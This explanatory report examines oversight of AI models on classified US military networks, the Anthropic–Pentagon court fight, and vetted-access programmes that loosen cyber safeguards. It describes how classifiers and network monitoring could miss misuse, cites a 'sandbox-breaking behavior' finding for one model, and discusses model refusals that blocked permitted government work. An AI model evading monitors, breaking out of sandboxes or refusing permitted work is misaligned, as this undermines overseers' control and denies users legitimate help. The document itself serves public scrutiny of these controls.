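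OpenAI also says that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" and will "help improve systems over time". That sounds more like studying failures and adjusting the safeguards afterwards than approving requests. OpenAI hasn't said how many researchers there are, which records they can read, or whether they can stop a request themselves.

The researchers could read only a small share of the traffic in any case. The Pentagon says its staff generated tens of millions of prompts in five months, apparently on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. If classified use reached even a small fraction of that volume, the researchers would depend on automated classifiers to choose what to read.

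OpenAI can send a separate group of engineers to combatant commands. They might notice misuse while fixing something else, but their job is to make the system useful to the people they would be reporting.

### What can a cleared engineer tell her employer?

An AI company's engineer who works on a classified network can tell her employer very little about what she sees there, unless the person she tells is also cleared. Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a combatant command finds that a unit is using the model to track Americans. If the details are classified, her nondisclosure agreement forbids her from describing them to a manager who lacks a clearance or a need to know.

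She has some lawful options. A federal whistleblower law for defence contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701, protects employees who report a violation of law to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the officials managing the contract, or company staff who handle misconduct. It doesn't permit her to give classified details to people who aren't entitled to them. It also may not protect her if the unit broke one of OpenAI's red lines without breaking the law.

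A company with a facility clearance must have some cleared senior managers, so OpenAI could arrange for such reports to reach one of them. That manager might then have to recommend that the company end a large contract, without being allowed to tell colleagues why. OpenAI hasn't described a procedure for this.

The engineer could probably share unclassified technical findings with OpenAI, such as that a classifier blocks too many harmless documents. OpenAI may therefore learn more about how well its safeguards perform than about what the military does with its models.

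### When the developer can't reach the network

OpenAI's agreement is "cloud-only", but a classified cloud is also separate from the public internet. Staff at OpenAI's headquarters can monitor activity there as they monitor ChatGPT only if they work in a secure facility connected to that network. Otherwise the company depends on cleared staff at another site.

If those staff lost access, the installed classifiers would presumably keep running without updates, and no one at OpenAI would read the prompts they flagged.

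The model would probably keep answering questions too. The Defense Department used Claude for months after breaking with Anthropic, which shows that a model can remain in use on a classified network after the relationship with its developer ends.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the agreement. The company hasn't said whether it could also switch off the model, or whether the government or the cloud provider would have to do it. If OpenAI doesn't control the machines, the model could keep running after the company ends the contract.

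The Pentagon is still working out how much access suppliers need. On 27 October 2026, Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, which will cover ways for vendors to reach customer data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study seems intended to speed up adoption, but a company that can reach customer data to fix a fault might also be able to see misuse.

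### How the government watches its own users

Anyone who logs in to a Defense Department computer sees a banner warning that the government may monitor what they do. On classified networks the monitoring is extensive. President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* in 2011, after a soldier gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. It required agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes, which look for employees who might leak, spy or commit sabotage.

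The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these networks, requires agencies to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and copy the files a user handles. These rules are general and predate chatbots, but they suggest that agencies can record the prompts an analyst types. The monitoring may still miss some prompts, because an AI agent can send hundreds on its own after one instruction, without anyone typing them.

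Insider-threat staff also look for signs of leaking, such as an analyst downloading thousands of files about a country she doesn't work on. But an analyst who asks a model for an exploit may look like she is doing her job, and only someone who knew her assignment could tell that the target was wrong.

The clearest published rule that mentions AI use is about record-keeping. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives has told agencies to keep records of AI use and results when staff rely on them for decisions or official business. These records can preserve evidence of misuse, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to look for it.

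| Form of oversight | What it can reach | Does it cover AI prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov's risk scores | Prompts to Claude Gov | Documented in the court record, but not who reads the scores |
| Monitoring of users on classified networks | Keystrokes, screens and files | Assumed from general rules |
| National Archives guidance | AI use that staff rely on in official business | Documented, for keeping records only |
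| Defense Department inspector general | The department's records, including classified ones | Assumed from general powers |
| Congressional committees | Briefings, documents and testimony | Assumed; a committee would have to ask |

The defence secretary can block the inspector general from investigating matters that involve sensitive operations or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, but the inspector general must then notify Congress.

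### Jack Teixeira's night shifts

The leak by Jack Teixeira is a useful test of vetting and network monitoring because he was subject to both. Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. Starting in 2022, he shared classified information, including documents about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents spread across the internet, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

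The people who vetted him had missed or discounted a warning. According to prosecutors, his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails.

The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, put most of the blame on Teixeira but also found serious failures in his unit. His supervisors knew of as many as four incidents. Colleagues had seen him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his job, and once saw him writing some of it on a note. Some of those who knew most deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction.

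Night-shift staff could also be alone in the secure facility for hours, and no one monitored what they printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Some of the electronic monitoring did work. An FBI affidavit cited logs showing that Teixeira had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" as the story was breaking. The logs helped convict him, but by then the documents were public.

A model's risk scores could fail in the same way. If an analyst's account produced forty high scores in a month and nobody read them, the agency might not discover the problem until it investigated the damage. A supervisor who did read them might decide, as Teixeira's did, that an informal warning was enough.

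The comparison isn't exact, because Teixeira stole documents rather than misusing a tool. A model with a working classifier could also refuse a request immediately, which a log can't do. Still, his case is a good reason not to treat a clearance and a monitored network as sufficient safeguards.

### Too few people to check the AI projects

The Pentagon oversees its AI projects through a separate system, which is short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible for the department's guidelines had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February.

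The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample out of more than 300. The survey covered whole projects, not the prompts that individual users write.

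A council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025, according to UA.News' summary of the GAO's findings. Officials told the GAO they didn't expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that puts the office under Michael. He is also in charge of getting AI into use quickly, so he now has to balance speed against caution.

The office has also become harder for outsiders to follow. It was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Now called the Super Intelligence Office, it lists only its top two officials on its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm in November who runs Maven.

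### Venezuela, Iran and the school in Minab

Most of what the public knows about the use of these models in operations comes from unnamed sources. The US military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), a notice to journalists that relays news reports. Claude's exact role isn't publicly known.

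During the war in Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The command struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how many targets Claude suggested, or how carefully officers checked them.

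A missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* relayed a New York Times report in which officials said that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June.

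No public evidence shows that Claude helped select the school. US officials said AI was probably not to blame, according to New York Times reporting that the journalist Karen Hao cited on Science Friday. But outdated data doesn't rule out a role for AI, because a model could have processed the old records and repeated the error. Military investigators could check whether this happened if the military kept the prompts and answers.

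Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, couldn't settle the question either, telling Bloomberg, "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision, and that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies.

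The Next Web objected that Amodei couldn't know whether the military had followed the principle without knowing how it had used Claude. That seems right. He may have been relying on his general understanding of how Maven works, but he would still have been making an assumption about this strike.

The court record would lead us to expect that he didn't know. The head of a company with cleared staff on the network might know more, but would have to give reporters much the same answer if the details were classified.

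### Warren's ten questions

Congress has struggled to get even the contracts. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions about the classified agreements with eight companies, with answers due by 20 July. She asked for the full text of each contract and any differences between them. She also asked whether the department uses AI to select targets, how it checks the results, and whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans.

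Warren had also written to Hegseth in March, and complained that the department had still given no details beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". She wrote to seven company chief executives the same day as her July letter, according to MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered her publicly, though it may have replied in private. A single senator can't compel an answer as a committee can with a subpoena.

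One of her questions, whether OpenAI's contract language had changed between 28 February and 1 May, already had a partial answer. OpenAI had said on 1 May that its agreement was the one it announced in early March, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). This doesn't rule out smaller amendments.

In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on how it keeps records of AI prompts and answers. They cited the Minab strike as an example of AI misuse, although the public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused it.

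*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, and within seven days about material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour. These reports would help the Pentagon oversee its suppliers, but Congress and the public wouldn't learn from them how the Pentagon's own staff use the models.

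### How much needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Prompts can reveal targets and sources. A description of what triggers a classifier would help a dishonest insider avoid it, and a list of which model does which job would show an enemy what to attack. Company contracts also contain trade secrets. When the government redacted the papers it gave The Intercept, it cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

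These reasons are much weaker for the limits on use. OpenAI published part of its contract the day after reaching the agreement, and neither side has said this harmed an operation. Warren asked for answers to be unclassified "to the maximum extent practicable", so the department could have put sensitive details in a classified annex for lawmakers.

The Pentagon could also publish totals without publishing prompts. Every year, the intelligence agencies release the number of foreign targets under a major wiretapping law and the number of searches for Americans' data. A comparable report on AI could give the number of requests on classified networks that classifiers flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many led to discipline.

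## Who has the final say over limits on use?

The Pentagon has the final say over which limits it will accept, because it can stop buying a model whose limits it dislikes. A developer can keep its limits only if it is willing to lose the business, as Anthropic was in February 2026. The lawsuits that followed are about whether the government may also declare such a developer a security risk. A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for it in September.

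### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In lethal autonomous warfare, a model could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike, all without a human decision.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for this use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, made the argument in emails to the Pentagon that the US District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and if a model fires the weapon itself, nobody can catch the mistake. This objection is technical, so better models could eventually resolve it.

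On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" and that existing law wasn't written for it. For example, an agency can lawfully buy phone-location records. An analyst working by hand might need days to piece together one person's movements, friendships and medical appointments from these records, which limits how many people she can follow. A model could do the same for millions. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

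The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military action. Elected officials decide what the military may do, and unlike a company's executives, they answer to voters. There is also the practical problem of "operational uncertainty", which, according to Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Suppose armed boats attack a ship faster than its crew can approve each shot, and the captain wants a model to direct the defence. He can't wait while lawyers work out whether the contract allows it.

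Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the court some evidence for this worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, the Pentagon's objection is strong, because a company that grants exceptions during a battle has something close to a veto. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. A fixed limit is less of a problem, since the department can plan around it and use another company's model.

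Anthropic's argument about weapons is a better reason for a supplier to set a limit than its argument about surveillance, because a manufacturer should know where its product fails. The surveillance argument is mostly a case for changing the law, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that this is a job for Congress. Still, a company can decline to take part without waiting for Congress.

### The deadline of 27 February

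Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's sworn statement, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

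At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the department. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

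Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

President Trump posted his order to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

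The formal decisions followed on 3 March, under two laws. Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. He called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In her final decision on 27 August, she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech.

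The government's own words were the best evidence. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

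The government had also kept working with the company. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

She also set aside the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress wrote it in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global technology supply chain, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Anthropic, by contrast, was an American company that had openly stated its terms. The law also gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

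Lin acknowledged that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. Anthropic therefore won protection from punishment but not the right to make the Pentagon accept its limits.

### When is a refusal a supply chain risk?

The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information-technology product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny or disrupt its use. Only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit can review decisions under this law.

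In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

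Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), focused on the restrictions inside the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles it calls a constitution, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse a task manipulates its design and denies the user a function. These restrictions had already stopped Claude from working for government users "on more than one occasion". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

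Anthropic argued that the law requires a bad motive, but the majority disagreed. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic also pointed out that it can't shut off or change a model after delivery. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the department will need new versions because it can't use systems "trapped in amber". If Claude helped plan raids this year and Anthropic trained the next version to refuse, the department would have to keep using an ageing model or do without that help.

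This is a realistic worry, but there was little evidence that Anthropic intended to do it. The two limits in dispute were only contractual. The department also tests each new version before using it, so it would have a good chance of finding a new refusal before an operation. But testing can't cover every situation, and if the department rejected a version, it would still need a suitable one.

The judges also worried about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that concern applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, so it's a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

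Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Her distinction makes sense because a saboteur depends on the customer not knowing about the fault. Anthropic had told the department about its limits, and the department could buy something else.

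Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. OpenAI could be in that position. The classifiers it says it controls would let it deny the department a function more directly than Anthropic could. The department has no reason to act against OpenAI while the two agree, but if they disagree, the ruling would make it harder for OpenAI to defend its control of the classifiers.

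Ordinary software companies could be affected too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the examples of a provider that can cut off a customer for not paying and a developer that can push updates to an application. On the majority's reading, the government could call either one a supply chain risk.

The law gives suppliers some protection. The defence secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must normally also let the supplier respond first. The majority interpreted both requirements in the government's favour. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each use of Claude. It also treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic had responded later and Hegseth hadn't changed his mind.

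### Why can both rulings stand?

Both rulings can stand because the judges reviewed different decisions under different laws. Katsas wrote that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
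| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have to get a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later chance to respond was enough |
| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | The court upheld it |

The two courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Both courts had the same basic facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The D.C. Circuit noted that the department had done business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety, and had pursued a deal even after Anthropic called for limits. This is good evidence that the contract was the main issue.

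But the contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop the boot maker from using Claude in its own office. Lin was reviewing that order, but the D.C. Circuit wasn't. Officials may have removed Claude from defence systems because of the contract and announced the wider boycott as a punishment.

The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Contractors can use it for other work, but the boundary is unclear. The National Law Review asks, for instance, whether the ban covers an accounting tool that indirectly supports a defence contract. Some companies may drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question. According to Mondaq, they don't have to unless a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing.

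### The position in November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argued that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

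*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept if routine software updates can now make a company a supply chain risk.

The full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and a rehearing wouldn't mean that Anthropic had won.

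The Pentagon showed no sign of softening its position in November. Freedom Bunker titled its report on Michael's CNBC interview that month *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*.

Civilian agencies may still buy Anthropic's products. After Lin's March ruling, the administration removed the supply-chain-risk labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors continue using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The September ruling doesn't bar sales to the rest of the government. Public spending records contain little about Anthropic's sales, so it's unclear how much these agencies buy. NASA had begun deploying Mythos, according to news reports in the California record.

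Congress could settle much of the dispute. It could limit § 4713 to adversaries, as it did with § 3252. The Pentagon could then still reject a supplier's terms, but it couldn't use § 4713 to label the supplier a security risk for insisting on them. Congress could also restrict the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data, which would make part of Anthropic's surveillance limit unnecessary. The Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand addresses incident reporting, not whether a developer may keep limits that the Pentagon rejects.

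## How do civilian security researchers get looser safeguards today?

Civilian security researchers get looser safeguards by applying to the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes, in which the company checks who an applicant is and what work they do, then relaxes some of the limits on their account. Neither lists a security clearance as a requirement. Both admit people who work alone, but only to the lowest tier.

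Most of what outsiders know about these programmes comes from the companies' own web pages, which are good evidence of the rules but not of how strictly the companies apply them. The rules change often, and those of early December 2026 differ considerably from those of the summer.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is the company's suite of security products.

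As OpenAI described it in August, Blue removes the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Red adds separate cyber models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

The two tiers give very different results on dangerous tasks. OpenAI tested its models on requests such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. Out of 1,000 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, would complete about 15 for an ordinary user and 20 for a user with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, would complete 950. OpenAI designed this test itself. The requests it chose were advanced, so Blue probably makes more difference to everyday work such as analysing malware.

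One sample request asked for a Mac program that gets past Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. A tester could use it to show a client what an intruder might steal, and a thief could use it to take over someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. OpenAI's previous cyber model refused, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol, even with Blue.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the cyber model on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, and on the standard version of a difficult exploit-writing test. For some researchers, the main benefit of Red is that the model does the task instead of refusing it.

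OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Astra. In August it delayed the model's release after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An individual with Blue now gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the family, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Only organisations approved for Red can loosen Astra's safeguards, according to OpenAI's Daybreak help page. The same applies to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

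Individuals may have less access now than they did in the summer. In August OpenAI wrote that both tiers were available to approved individuals. By late November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had it as an exception. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.1 and only to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the two differ only in their safeguards. This suggests that the extra freedom in Mythos comes from the filters around the model, not different training. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as the company's other recent models.

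According to SC Media, the filters on Fable 5, the first public model of the line, used a probe to monitor the model's internal activity and a classifier to make the final decision on anything the probe flagged. If the classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model that may also refuse it.

Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code but can't write exploits for them. Its filters also divert penetration testing (attacking a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses) and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic kept the pairing of Fable and Mythos when it released the next versions in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

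Anthropic says its cyber filters intervened about 60% less often with Fable 5.1 than before. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 60% with Fable 5.2. If both figures applied to the same work, 100 interventions would have fallen to 16. But Anthropic measured them across different products, and part of the first drop came from allowing vulnerability searches, not from a more accurate filter.

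### From Project Glasswing to an open application

Anthropic at first offered Mythos only through Project Glasswing, which it started so that the makers and operators of critical software could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The 50 or so original participants included Microsoft and Google. Anthropic added 150 more in June, among them power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

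The US government then restricted civilian access directly, through export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June. The government's concern was a report that Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them, though Anthropic said many weaker models could find the same flaws.

Other security professionals could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which covered the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. One successful applicant posted the approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). According to the email, dated 2 September, Claude would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounty work (reporting flaws in a company's products for payment) by default.

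On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1 to all of them. The terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an organisation.
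- Specialized Access adds tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, and members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for current models.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only certain US organisations could use it. Five weeks later, individuals with a paid account and an identity document could apply for access. But penetration testing is now restricted to a tier that isn't open to individuals, so the new rules gave individuals a stronger model for a narrower range of work than the September email described.

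Government work doesn't necessarily help an applicant. Anthropic wrote in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

Some defenders can use Mythos without joining the programme. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, runs Mythos in the background to scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a repair can't steer the model towards an attack. The distinction is sensible, but the product doesn't help a researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

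The table compares the tiers as of early December.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults on a paid plan; organisations | Organisations | Individuals on a paid plan; organisations | Organisations |
| What the company checks | Identity, account security and intended use; business identity for organisations | Business identity, suitability and intended use | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of testing experience and the organisation's word that it runs background checks; the US government helps review Specialized applicants |
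| Which safeguards change | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Also fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Fewer blocks on defensive work with Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Also fewer blocks on penetration testing and exploit development |
| What stays blocked or forbidden | Many advanced exploit requests; any target the user has no permission to test | Some high-risk requests; any target the user has no permission to test | Exploit development; in every tier, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage | The same list, without the limit on exploit development |
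| How the company monitors use | OpenAI lists monitoring as a control but gives little detail | As for Blue | Anthropic retains data, and staff can review automated flags | As for Defense Access |
| How a user loses access | A lapse in account security or plan, or a policy decision by OpenAI | A breach of the programme's terms | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation | As for Defense Access |

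### Applying as an independent researcher

Suppose an independent researcher buys a home router whose manufacturer runs a bug bounty. She finds an apparent flaw and writes a short program, a proof-of-concept exploit, that seems to take advantage of it. She wants a model to help her run the program against her own router and confirm that the flaw is real. The manufacturer's rules allow this test.

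If she asks Fable 5.2, its filters will probably treat the request as penetration testing or exploit writing and pass it to Opus 4.8. So she applies to Anthropic for Defense Access, which takes a few steps:

1. She signs in to Anthropic's verification site from a paid account and chooses to apply as an individual.
2. She shows a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.
3. She describes her work and can add links that Anthropic can check, such as her public bug bounty profile. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn page usually isn't enough.
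4. She accepts the terms and waits for a decision, which Anthropic aims to make within two days. If it turns her down, she can apply again after seven days.

Once Anthropic approves her, the looser safeguards switch on automatically. On the cheapest paid plan she has to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

Her request should fall within Defense Access, which covers "vulnerability triage and validation" and is intended for bug bounty hunters, among others. But if the program only crashes the router and she asks Mythos to extend it to take full control, she is probably asking for exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. She can't get that as an individual. Anthropic's published terms don't define where validation ends and development begins, and a proof of concept is itself a small exploit. The company also warns that its safeguards may still block approved users from doing permitted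 work.

She could set up a company and apply for Red Team Access through it. The company would need evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without that or a similar credential, it would need a year of business registration and at least two testers with professional certificates. A skilled researcher who works alone could easily fail both tests.

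For OpenAI's Blue tier, she must first secure her account. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and a physical security key. A passkey on her phone doesn't count. She can then start the identity check if OpenAI offers Daybreak in her region.

Once approved, she gets the looser safeguards only if she turns on a Daybreak switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and chooses a model that Blue covers, such as GPT-6 Sol. If she picks Astra, the standard safeguards still apply.

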